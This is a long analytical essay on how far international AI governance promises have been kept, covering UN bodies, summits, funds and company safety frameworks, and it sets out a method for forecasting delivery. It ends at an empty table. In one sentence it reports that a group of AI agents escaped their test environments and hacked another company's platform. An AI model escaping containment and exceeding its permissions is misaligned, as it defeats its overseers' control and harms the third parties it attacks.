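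These promises were also easy to keep. The Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, and its two co-chairs end each session by writing a summary. According to the United Nations, more than 3,000 people attended the first session, including delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", such as the need for international cooperation and for protecting children from harm, but these are their own observations and are not binding. The summary also seems to have been slow to appear, judging by the headline of CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. As with the G7's promises to hold discussions, a forecaster should have been confident that the meeting would happen and thought a binding agreement very unlikely.

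The panel has done somewhat more than the minimum. Its July report warned that the rapid spread of AI could worsen global inequality, according to Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). It then responded quickly, for a new UN body, to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. Its September brief on AI agents described the incident two months after it happened.

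Its influence is harder to assess. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier. But the White House's science adviser told the Security Council the same month that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, reached a narrow deal on AI incidents directly with each other.

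The international AI summits have a similar record. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. At Bletchley, governments planned to hold the second summit within six months and the third after a year. They held them after six and a half months and 15 months.

Governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim version for the Seoul summit, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The report had a named chair, a secretariat funded by the British government and a summit as its deadline, a combination few other summit promises had.

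The summits' declarations have gained signatures without becoming any more binding. About 60 governments signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80, including both, endorsed the Delhi one. The increase may reflect the wording as much as how far governments agree.

### Current AI's $400 million

France announced Current AI at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. The foundation makes grants for "public interest" AI, such as open datasets and tools that anyone can use. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) described it as a "$400 million investment" from the French government, other governments, charities and companies. Its listed core partners included Google, Salesforce and the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

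That announcement gave a total but did not say how much each partner would contribute, or when. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, called the money an initial endowment, which would normally mean the foundation already held it. The Next Web's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (July 2026) called the money commitments and put the French share at €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total. Without signed agreements or a payment schedule, an outsider should treat the $400 million as pledges.

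Nine governments were listed as country partners at the launch, which makes the total look more broadly funded than it probably is. The eight besides France, including Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, promised to support the partnership and promote AI in the public interest, but the announcement mentioned no money from them.

Current AI made its first grants 16 months after its launch, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The Next Web, drawing on chief executive Ayah Bdeir's interview with TechCrunch, puts the grants at $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the announced total. Asked whether so little could make a difference, Bdeir said that "scale is not always the measure" and called judging by scale typical of big technology companies.

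The 0.8% understates what the foundation has done, because it covers only grants. Current AI also worked with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology unit, on a pocket-sized device that answers spoken questions without an internet connection. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) reports that the prototype handled more than 22 languages in a demonstration at the Delhi summit in February. In July, ten organisations including Hugging Face and Mozilla built an open-source chatbot for the foundation in seven weeks. Partners did much of this work, so it cost Current AI less than working alone would have.

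Current AI's first grants also match the priorities it listed at its launch, which were data, openness and accountability. They pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. Current AI would probably get the top score under the standards the G7 Research Group uses for governments.

Current AI has made little progress towards its larger goal. Kahn reported at the launch that it wanted to raise $2.5 billion over five years. By July 2026, 17 months later, its commitments were still a little over $400 million, so it had announced almost no new money. Steady progress from $400 million would have brought the total to about $1 billion by then. If the five years began at the launch, Current AI now needs to raise about $49 million a month to reach its goal.

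The goal may also have become easier to meet. Kahn wrote that the foundation wanted to "raise" the $2.5 billion, while The Next Web wrote that it was aiming to "mobilise" it. If Current AI itself used the word "mobilise", the total could eventually include money that other organisations spend on related projects, as climate finance totals do. A forecasting question about the $2.5 billion should specify whether that money counts.

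Current AI's slow start is normal for a new fund. It had to hire staff, write grant rules and find organisations able to use the money, and the loss and damage fund took much longer to get close to its first payment. But the low payout after 16 months is weak evidence of whether the other $397 million exists. The best evidence would be accounts showing how much cash each funder had paid in.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

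The Global Fund for AI is empty because it is still only a recommendation, not because donors are late. In September 2024 a UN advisory body called for the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country at least a basic ability to use and adapt AI. World leaders did not agree to create it. In the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted that month, they asked the secretary-general to propose voluntary ways of paying for AI training and equipment (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*).

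António Guterres met that request on 2 July 2025 with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The report proposed a fund with an initial $1–3 billion to help the countries with the least AI capacity pay for skills, computing power, data and a national AI strategy over two to four years. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

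*Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (UN News, 2026) reports that Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of that range, at the Delhi summit in February 2026. In July he pressed for the fund again in Geneva. The United Nations, listing what he did there, writes that he "announced" other initiatives but only "pressed for" this one, and it names no donor or sum. Forecasters should therefore treat the $3 billion as a target, not as money that anyone has pledged.

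Most of the report's ideas for raising money would still depend on donors' goodwill. One is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. The report compares this with Unitaid, a health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. But governments impose that charge, so airlines can't decline to collect it.

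The Digital Solidarity Fund is a closer comparison, because it also relied on a voluntary percentage, which few public buyers adopted.

An AI fund could also issue bonds, as Gavi does, so that it can spend money before donors provide it. Investors lend to Gavi this way because governments have made legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years. Bonds could speed up an AI fund's spending, but only if donors first made much firmer commitments than they have so far.

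The response to a smaller UN appeal, for help bringing participants from developing countries to the first Dialogue, hints at how keen donors are. The UN publishes the names of all four contributors, and the Slovak foreign ministry is the only government among them. The others are two German political foundations and the ASEAN Foundation. This is weak evidence, since governments can pay for delegates in other ways, but it does not suggest that many donors are waiting to give to a larger fund.

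The fund also comes at a bad time. Aid from rich countries fell by 23% in 2025, and the United States, which would normally be a large donor, opposes a stronger UN role in AI. Guterres, the fund's main advocate, leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor could take up the idea, but would have other priorities and much the same donors.

The UN report also mentions that the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved in early 2025 to create a $60 billion fund for AI across the continent. That is 20 times the UN's target and more than 70 times what the loss and damage fund has raised. The report warned that several recent AI funding announcements had not clearly identified where the money would come from. It didn't name them, but forecasters should first ask where the African fund's money would come from.

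### Training places and a list of 350 commitments

In May 2026 the UN launched a hub where organisations can list work related to the Global Dialogue. By the July session the hub listed more than 350 "commitments, announcements and initiatives". The UN describes the hub as voluntary and checks entries against eligibility criteria.

The number 350 does not measure promises, because an initiative may have been running for years and an announcement may commit nobody to anything. Partner2Connect has the same weakness, and its host, ITU, is part of the secretariat that runs the Dialogue. The new hub closed its first round of submissions on 23 June 2026, so it is too early to expect results. Forecasters will be able to judge it if the UN publishes who is responsible for each entry, what they will do and by when.

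The same promise can also appear more than once. In Delhi in February, Guterres welcomed governments' response to his proposal for a global network on AI capacity building. In July the UN listed the same network among the initiatives he announced in Geneva, so someone adding up announcements would count it twice.

China has offered 5,000 AI training places, one of the few promises in this area with a number attached. It should be easy to keep. Even the small Climate Technology Centre and Network trained about 3,000 people in 2025, and China runs far larger training programmes for officials from developing countries. China also controls both the money and the courses, so it doesn't need another party to act.

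How much good the places do will depend on what they are, which could be anything from a two-day online seminar to a year at a university, and on whether people fill them, finish the courses and use what they learn. If a forecasting question asks only whether China will provide 5,000 places by a reasonable date, the answer is very probably yes, though it would rest on China's own count.

### New institutions

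Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It gained signatories quickly, with 29 by 16 July 2026, and others have signed since.

Besides signatures, the World AI Cooperation Organization needs a budget, staff and, where national law requires it, ratifications before it can open. The number of signatories does not show whether these are in place. Four of the nine bodies for which the African Union adopted treaties never opened, which is a reason for caution. But unlike those bodies, this organisation has a rich host government that wants it to exist. China could pay for the building and the first staff on its own, as it has for other institutions it has sponsored.

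That makes it likely that an office will open. It is much less certain that the organisation will do what its name implies, because members other than China would have to contribute money, data or technology. Forecasters should therefore ask separate questions about its entry into force, its opening and its first project with more than one funder.

The Global Partnership on AI is the oldest of these bodies. Fifteen members, including Canada and France, founded it in June 2020 to bring governments and experts together on AI projects. It held annual summits, and its expert groups produced reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. In July 2024 its members agreed to combine it with the OECD's own AI work in a joint partnership of 44 countries that kept the name.

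Whether this counts as failure depends on the question. The partnership lasted less than five years as a separate body, but its name, most of its members and part of its work survived. The OECD had hosted its secretariat from the start, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Some forecasters would call it a merger and others a rescue, so a question about the "survival" of an AI body should specify whether such a case counts.

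The members of the network of AI safety institutes have kept their first promise, but the network's purpose has changed. Several governments created institutes after the Bletchley summit to test advanced AI models. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU said they intended to make these institutes work together. The network's ten members first met six months later in San Francisco, and by mid-2025 they had run three joint testing exercises.

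As the politics shifted, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States replaced "safety" in its institute's name with "standards and innovation". In December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The technical work they originally promised continued, but governments that joined to cooperate on safety now belong to a network with a narrower remit.

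Some of the money linked to the network was less secure. At the San Francisco meeting, governments and a foundation announced more than $11 million, mainly for research on AI-generated content. About $3.8 million of that was to come from USAID, the American aid agency. The Trump administration took office two months later and dismantled the agency. As with American pledges to climate and health funds, the risk came from the change of government, and a forecaster could have seen that risk on the day of the announcement.

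### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each promised that before the Paris summit in February 2025 it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks from its most advanced models. This is the most useful company promise for forecasters because it had named signatories, a specific document to publish and a deadline.

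Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by around the deadline, according to METR, an American research non-profit that studies risks from AI. About half of the frameworks appeared in the last week or so before the summit. The twelve companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, although xAI's framework was only a draft. The other eight included IBM, Mistral, Samsung and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). At the end of 2025 the number was still 12.

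That is a 60% delivery rate, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their frameworks before they signed in Seoul. Of the other 17 companies, nine (53%) published one. The deadline seems to have mattered for these nine, because so many of them published just before it. A company that would have written a framework anyway had no particular reason to release it in the first ten days of February.

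Later frameworks will be harder to credit to the Seoul summit. EU rules on the most capable models took effect in August 2025, and under the accompanying code of practice, developers of those models should write a safety and security framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. IBM and Mistral have signed the code, so if either publishes a framework now, the law will probably deserve more of the credit than the summit.

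The companies also promised to set thresholds in their frameworks beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. In the extreme, they promised not to develop or release a model if they could not do so.

The frameworks have scored poorly for content. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would accept or to say which capabilities would make them pause development.

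SaferAI scored the frameworks against what it thinks good risk management requires, which is more than companies agreed to in Seoul, so the scores do not mean that companies broke 65% to 92% of their promises. Some of its criteria do overlap with the Seoul promise, most importantly thresholds for a pause, which were missing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, also graded companies twice in 2025, on a wider range of safety practices. The highest overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI smarter than humans.

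Both groups want companies to do more, so their standards are demanding. A third assessment, by researchers including Jennifer Wang and Rishi Bommasani, checked 16 companies' public behaviour against their own voluntary promises to the White House, made from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and the best, OpenAI's, was 83%. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17%. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers could only count what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security.

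Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Both companies still count towards the 12 because they still have frameworks, but their promise not to build a model whose risks they can't control is weaker than it was at the deadline.

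Companies made new voluntary promises at the Delhi summit, including sharing aggregated data on how people use AI and improving testing in more languages. These are vaguer than the Seoul promise, so it will be harder to tell whether a company has broken them.

### Who is keeping count

No one has tracked all of these promises in one place. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, plans to track commitments on AI. This could help a great deal, because most of the evidence so far comes from the bodies making the promises or from campaigners. But the Partnership's members include companies whose promises it would be tracking, and ITU has the same problem with the companies that fund Partner2Connect. The tracker will be more useful if it keeps abandoned promises on the list and counts companies that do not reply as not having shown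 delivery.

The table below shows the record so far. "Too young" means the deadline has not passed, or there is no deadline and the promise is less than two years old. Current AI's $400 million is also too young, but its grants are far enough along to give a figure.

| Promise | Amount | Deadline | Latest stage reached | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meetings and reports** | | | | |
| Scientific report on AI safety (Bletchley, November 2023) | One report | The following summits | Interim report May 2024, full report January 2025, second edition February 2026 | Kept |
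| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | Annual reports and sessions | First session July 2026 | Preliminary report and first session, July 2026 | Kept |
| **Money** | | | | |
| Current AI (February 2025) | $400 million | None stated | $3.2 million in grants, June 2026 | 0.8% granted |
| Current AI's longer-term goal (February 2025) | $2.5 billion | About 2030 | Just over $400 million committed, July 2026 | Too young, but behind schedule |
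| Global Fund for AI (proposed July 2025) | $3 billion | None | Proposal, July 2026 | No pledge to judge |
| African AI fund (early 2025) | $60 billion | None stated | Summit resolution to create it | Too young |
| **Capacity building** | | | | |
| UN partnerships hub (May 2026) | More than 350 entries | Varies by entry | Entries listed, July 2026 | Too young |
| Chinese training offer | 5,000 places | None stated | Offer | Too young |
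| **Institutions** | | | | |
| Global Partnership on AI (June 2020) | One body | None | Merged into OECD work, July 2024 | Opened, then merged |
| Network of AI safety institutes (May 2024) | One network | None | Launched November 2024, renamed December 2025 | Kept, with a narrower brief |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2025) | One body | None stated | 29 signatories in July 2026, others since | Too young |
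| **Company promises** | | | | |
| Safety frameworks (Seoul, May 2024) | 20 companies | February 2025 | 12 published, graded 8–35% for content | 60% published |

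## How should a forecaster discount an announcement from a new AI body?

The right discount depends on what the body has announced. A meeting with a date and a named organiser needs almost no discount. A new fund with no signed agreements behind its headline total needs a heavy discount, and a fund that exists only as a proposal needs a heavier one. The procedure below gives Current AI about an even chance of having awarded $20 million in grants, 5% of its announced $400 million, by the end of 2027. It gives the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI about a 2% chance of receiving $1 billion in cash by the end of 2028.

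The procedure has five steps and needs only simple arithmetic. Most errors come from the first two steps, before any calculation starts.

### Step 1: name a stage, an amount and a date

Nobody can score the question "Will the UN's AI fund succeed?", because people who agree on all the facts could still answer it differently. The United Nations tracks the request that led to the fund's proposal by a single milestone, which required the secretary-general to submit a report on financing options by 25 September 2025. It marks that milestone as completed, so a forecaster asked whether the UN would carry out the request should have said yes, even though the fund has no donors.

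A forecaster needs to define the stage as well as name it. The UN's small Digital Cooperation Fund supports work on digital policy, including AI governance. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) gives its total commitments as $8.6 million in March 2026. The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that donors had paid in $8.58 million by the end of 2025. Either donors pay as soon as they sign, or the fund lists only money it has received. In the second case, the share of commitments paid would be close to 100% however unreliable the donors were.

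A better question is "Will a UN-administered Global Fund for AI have received at least $1 billion in cash by 31 December 2028, according to its published accounts?" The question should also state whether an AI programme inside an existing UN fund counts, and it should resolve as no if the accounts never appear. Otherwise, the record would leave out bodies that publish nothing, which probably have the least to report.

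### Step 2: choose the reference class by the kind of promise

The argument for starting from past cases comes from research on planning. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, describes a team, including Kahneman, that set out to write a school curriculum. Its members, one of them a curriculum expert, expected to need 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman asked how similar teams had done, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Kahneman and Lovallo call reasoning from the details of a plan the inside view, and reasoning from similar cases the outside view.

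The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a method called reference class forecasting, described in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The forecaster picks a class of past projects, finds the full spread of their results, and places the new project within it. Flyvbjerg's example is a tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners estimated £320 million, including £64 million for overruns. Based on past rail projects, they needed about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The city later built a tram line on a different route for £776 million. The comparison is loose, but even the outside view may have been too optimistic.

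The evidence that looking for comparison classes improves forecasts comes mainly from the Good Judgment Project, a team the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training that included this technique improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over an untrained group. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner recommend that forecasters start with how often similar events happen and then adjust for the details of the case. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within about a year, so its results are weaker evidence for pledges that take five years.

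None of this research establishes which reference class a forecaster should choose, and a forecaster can justify almost any number by choosing the class to fit it. The best protection is to pick the class before looking at its rate. Who has to act and what they have to do should guide the choice more than the subject does. A new AI fund has more in common with the loss and damage fund, which also had to build a grant system from nothing, than with an AI summit.

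A forecaster may need different reference classes for different questions about the same new body. According to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), a UN-backed network of AI training centres formally opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 after nearly two years of preparation. Representatives of institutions in 12 countries and of the African Union signed its framework, and its members plan joint courses and shared computing and data. A forecaster should put the chance that the network will run a course by the end of 2027 at about 90%, because the similar Climate Technology Centre and Network trained twice as many people as it had aimed to. To estimate whether the network will have achieved its aims after five years, the forecaster should start from the 36% of Johannesburg partnerships whose output matched their aims.

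### Step 3: multiply the rates in order

Money has to pass through each stage to reach the next, so the expected share at the end is the product of the rates along the way. Suppose a new AI body announces $100 million. These rates are invented:

| Stage | Share that passes | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Money that is new | 0.70 | $70.0m |
| Donors sign agreements for it | 0.90 | $63.0m |
| Donors pay by the date | 0.85 | $53.6m |
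| Recipients spend it by the date | 0.50 | $26.8m |

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.27. Each rate applies only to the money that passed the stage before it. If the forecast question doesn't depend on whether the money is new, the forecaster should leave out the first rate, 0.7, which raises the result to 0.38.

The result is most sensitive to the least certain input. For a new body, that is usually the last one, the share spent, because nobody has seen the body spend anything. If that share could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the final estimate ranges from 0.16 to 0.37, so an hour finding out how the body makes grants is more useful than an hour refining the other rates.

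Multiplying rates from different reference classes can produce a meaningless number. The rates from the Global Fund's seventh round can be multiplied together. Donors signed for about 88% of the adjusted pledges and paid 97% of what they had signed for, which gives the 86% that the fund reports. But multiplying the 94% of pledges signed at the Green Climate Fund by the Global Fund's 86%, and then by the 30% of World Bank projects that succeeded in connecting poor or remote areas, gives a meaningless 24%. The 86% already allows for donors who never signed, so the calculation counts them twice, and the 30% is a share of projects that achieved their aims, not a share of money spent.

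Multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of hurdles can also give too low an estimate. Someone who considers each hurdle separately tends to forget what clearing the earlier ones would imply. If donors signed agreements worth $1 billion for a UN fund on AI, they would have to be much keener than they are today, so the forecaster should assign a higher chance that they would go on to pay.

### Step 4: with few cases, use a beta distribution

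A reference class for AI promises may hold only ten cases, so any rate drawn from it is rough. A beta distribution is a standard way to show how rough. Its two parameters here are the number of promises kept and the number broken, and its mean is the number kept divided by the total.

If bodies kept 3 of 10 similar promises, the distribution for the true rate is Beta(3,7), which has a mean of 30% and a 90% chance that the rate is between about 10% and 55%. Two new cases should change this estimate only slightly. If one promise is kept and one is broken, the forecaster adds one to each number and gets Beta(4,8), with a mean of 33% and a 90% range of about 14% to 56%.

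If bodies kept none of three promises, the simple success rate is zero, which implies that the fourth cannot succeed. The usual remedy when there are very few cases is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a Beta(1,4) distribution with a mean of 20%.

Old cases that only loosely resemble the new promise should count for less. Halving the counts of 3 kept and 7 broken promises gives Beta(1.5, 3.5). The mean is still 30%, but two new cases, one kept and one broken, would raise it to 36%, compared with 33% if the old cases had full weight.

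Some of the record supports only a rough forecast. Of the nine African Union bodies with an adopted treaty, five opened, or 56%. The distribution for five that opened and four that did not runs from about 29% to 81%, so a forecast for China's World AI Cooperation Organization based on those nine treaties could reasonably fall anywhere in that range. Cases also need to be independent. The AI companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul faced the same deadline and publicity, and they watched one another, so for predicting how companies will respond to the next summit, they are closer to one case than to 20.

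### Step 5: treat a large donor separately

One American pledge made up about two-thirds of the total for the Pandemic Fund's 2024 round, but a donor with a smaller share can also determine whether a fund receives nearly all its pledges. Suppose a donor holds 36% of a fund's pledges and has an 80% chance of paying in full, while the others are certain to pay. The expected share of pledges paid is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.8, or about 93%. But the fund receives either everything or 64%, so the chance that it gets at least 90% of its pledges is only 80%.

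The 36% is close to the American share of the Global Fund's latest round ($4.6 billion of $12.65 billion). In this example, the large donor doesn't affect the answer to a question with a threshold of 60%, but it decides the answer for any threshold above 64%. A forecaster should therefore compare the question's threshold with what the fund would hold if its largest donor paid nothing.

### What each kind of error costs

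Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score, so it helps to know which version a platform uses.

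Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of delivery to promises that bodies keep 40% of the time. The squared error is 0.01 for the four in ten promises that are kept and 0.81 for the other six. The average is 0.49, about twice the 0.25 the forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

| True rate | Forecast | Average score | Average score for forecasting the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
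| 85% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The cynic in the second row does worse. A forecaster who had learned from the record of AI funds to give every announcement a 10% chance would have given the same chance to the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue, which met on schedule. Well-informed people can also be too pessimistic, as the OECD was in its scenarios for climate finance.

The average score equals a fixed part, set by the uncertainty of the event, plus the square of the forecaster's error. An error of 50 percentage points adds 0.25, while an error of 5 points adds 0.0025. Choosing the right reference class therefore improves the score far more than refining the estimate drawn from it.

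### Do climate and health rates carry over to AI?

Most of the measured rates come from governments paying into climate and health funds. AI bodies rely more on companies and private foundations, which can move much faster. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, launched a $50 million fund for community organisations in September 2025. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that by December it had awarded $40.5 million, or 81% of the fund, to 208 of them. No climate or health fund in the record has awarded that share of its money within about three months. The foundation then gave out the remaining $9.5 million. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that it awarded another $50 million to 163 organisations in October 2026.

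These were easy grants to make, however. The money went to existing non-profits in the United States, with no conditions on how they used it, and one organisation both owned the money and chose the recipients. A harder test will be the OpenAI Foundation's March 2026 pledge of $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). The October awards come to 5% of that, though the foundation may well count other grants toward the pledge.

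When several funders share a programme, the pace of awards looks more typical. Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations, pledged $500 million in October 2025, according to *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Cummings, 2026). That total is uncertain because it comes from a company blog whose breakdown of the first grants doesn't add up. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows that $10 million of the first $18 million was for a future open call, so the coalition had awarded about $8 million, or 1.6% of the pledge, after seven months. The open call began on 10 September 2026 and accepts only American non-profits (Humanity AI, 2026).

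Private funding could also fall, as aid did in 2025. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of AI safety philanthropy at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two stock-market listings. If share prices fell, many donors would have less to give at once. Some bodies also share donors. The Ford and MacArthur foundations back both Current AI and Humanity AI. The Omidyar Network, which also funds Current AI according to Fortune (2025), has given $750,000 to the Digital Cooperation Fund. Forecasters who treat these bodies as independent cases will be too confident in their estimates.

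Rivalry between states is another reason to expect AI promises to do better. China wants to be seen helping poorer countries with AI, and a Chinese centre at Fudan University led the temporary secretariat of the new training network. A government competing for influence has reason to finish what it announces. But rivalry helps only with promises that one side can carry out alone. The United States and China took opposite positions at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI, in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. If a pooled fund needs money from both, or from allies of both, that money will be harder to raise than it was for a vaccine fund.

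AI promises have also moved quickly so far, and the UN's new panel and Dialogue produced their first results within a year. The speed of the field makes late delivery more harmful. A computing grant that arrives three years late is still of some use, but the skills and tools the recipient meant to build may be out of date by then, much as vaccine doses lost their value when they arrived after the wave of infections.

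However, aid budgets are falling, and the OECD projects further cuts to 2028. AI has no established claim on what is left. There are also no regular fundraising rounds, and the Digital Cooperation Fund shows what can happen without them. Its donors paid in $7.16 million by the end of 2024 and only $1.42 million in 2025, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office. Nine of its 12 donors gave nothing in 2025, and Switzerland was the only government that contributed.

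The UN's design for an AI fund would not fix this. In its 2025 report, the UN proposes to copy the country committees and independent reviewers of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and its practice of paying grantees as they reach agreed targets. But the UN also suggests that the AI fund could be time-limited, with an exit strategy. It would then lack the health fund's fundraising rounds every three years, which seem to keep donors paying. Payment by results would probably slow the spending too, since the fund would start with the countries that have the weakest institutions.

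On balance, the delivery rates for new climate and health funds are a fair starting point, while those for established funds are a poor guide because AI has no established fund. I would lower the new-fund rates for government money because of the aid cuts, and raise them for private money only when the donor both owns the money and chooses who gets it.

### Forecast 1: Current AI's grants

The question is whether Current AI will have awarded at least $20 million in total grants to named recipients by 31 December 2027. Current AI also pays for its own work and has a deal with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build open AI systems for Japanese and for communities that large models do not serve, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Those costs would not count.

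| Input | Value | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Grants awarded by June 2026 | $3.2m | Measured |
| Total announced | Just over $400m | Measured as an announcement, not as cash |
| New funds that awarded at least 5% of their money within two to three years | 2 of 3 | Measured |
| Starting point from those funds | 60% | Calculated |
| Current AI has enough cash to award $20m | 95% | Judged |
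| It then holds at least two more grant rounds by the date | 80% | Judged |
| Those rounds then total at least $16.8m | 60% | Judged |
| Chain of the three judged inputs | 46% | Calculated |
| **Forecast** | **50%** | Judged, between 46% and 60% |

Of the three funds, the Pandemic Fund had awarded about 44% of its opening money by the end of 2024, the Digital Cooperation Fund had passed on 66% of its money by the end of 2025, and the loss and damage fund had awarded nothing by mid-2026. Counting the first two as successes and the third as a failure, then adding one imaginary case of each, gives a Beta(3,2) distribution with a mean of 60%. This is a weak reference class because the Digital Cooperation Fund gives its money to UN agencies, which is easier than finding and checking small organisations in several countries.

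Current AI's pace of grantmaking is more doubtful than its funding. France's €100 million would cover the $20 million threshold about five times over, so any one donor's failure to pay would not matter. Current AI awarded about $0.2 million a month in its first 16 months and would have to average more than $0.9 million a month from July 2026 to reach the threshold. But it spent most of those 16 months getting started, and two rounds the size of Humanity AI's first grants and open call would be enough.

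The forecast depends heavily on the amount. For $100 million, the chance that the rounds would be large enough falls to perhaps 10%, which brings the overall forecast to about 8%. For a single further grant of any size, the forecast should be above 90%. A second round of $8 million or more by mid-2027 would justify raising the 50% forecast to about 75%, and no news by then would justify cutting it to about 25%.

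### Forecast 2: the UN's Global Fund for AI

As in the first step, the question is whether a UN-administered Global Fund for AI will have received at least $1 billion in cash, the bottom of the range the UN proposed, by 31 December 2028.

| Input | Value | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Money pledged so far | None known | Measured |
| Comparable new funds that opened with at least $1bn | 1 of 4 | Measured |
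| The UN opens the fund by the end of 2027 | 40% | Judged |
| Donors then pledge at least $1bn by mid-2028 | 15% | Judged |
| They then pay at least $1bn by the end of 2028 | 25–50% | Judged |
| Chain | 1.5–3% | Calculated |
| **Forecast** | **2%** | Judged |

Opening the fund would be legally easy because the UN could run it as a trust fund, as it does the Digital Cooperation Fund, without a treaty. The 40% reflects doubt that anyone would want to open an empty fund after its main advocate leaves office, and the chance that donors would prefer to add money to an existing one.

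The Pandemic Fund started with more than $1 billion, while the loss and damage fund, Current AI and the Digital Cooperation Fund started with less. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to this record gives two successes in six cases, or 33%. The forecast is less than half that because the Pandemic Fund raised its money soon after a pandemic and with American support, whereas the United States opposes a larger UN role in AI and other donors are cutting aid.

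The last rate is a range because it depends on who the donors are. Governments had paid only 55% of their pledges to the loss and damage fund after about two years, so a round that barely reached $1 billion would very likely miss the date. But a billion dollars for AI might come from one company or one rich government that could pay at once. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged that much in a year for its own grants, and Guterres said in Delhi that even $3 billion was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations. The chance that one donor decides to pay is the main reason not to set the rate below 1%.

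The forecast would be much higher for a smaller threshold. If the threshold were $10 million, a little more than the Digital Cooperation Fund has raised, the new fund might have a 60% chance of reaching it once open, and the overall forecast would be about 24%. Either forecast should change most on news of a signed contribution agreement with a named donor, and hardly at all after another speech in favour of the fund.

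### Suggested ranges by kind of promise

The ranges below are judgments based on the measured rates in the last column. Some are probabilities and some are shares of money, so they can't all go into the same calculation. Within a range, a forecaster should choose a higher value if an agreement has been signed or the money is already in a budget, and a lower one if an election falls before the payment date.

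| Kind of promise | What the range describes | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
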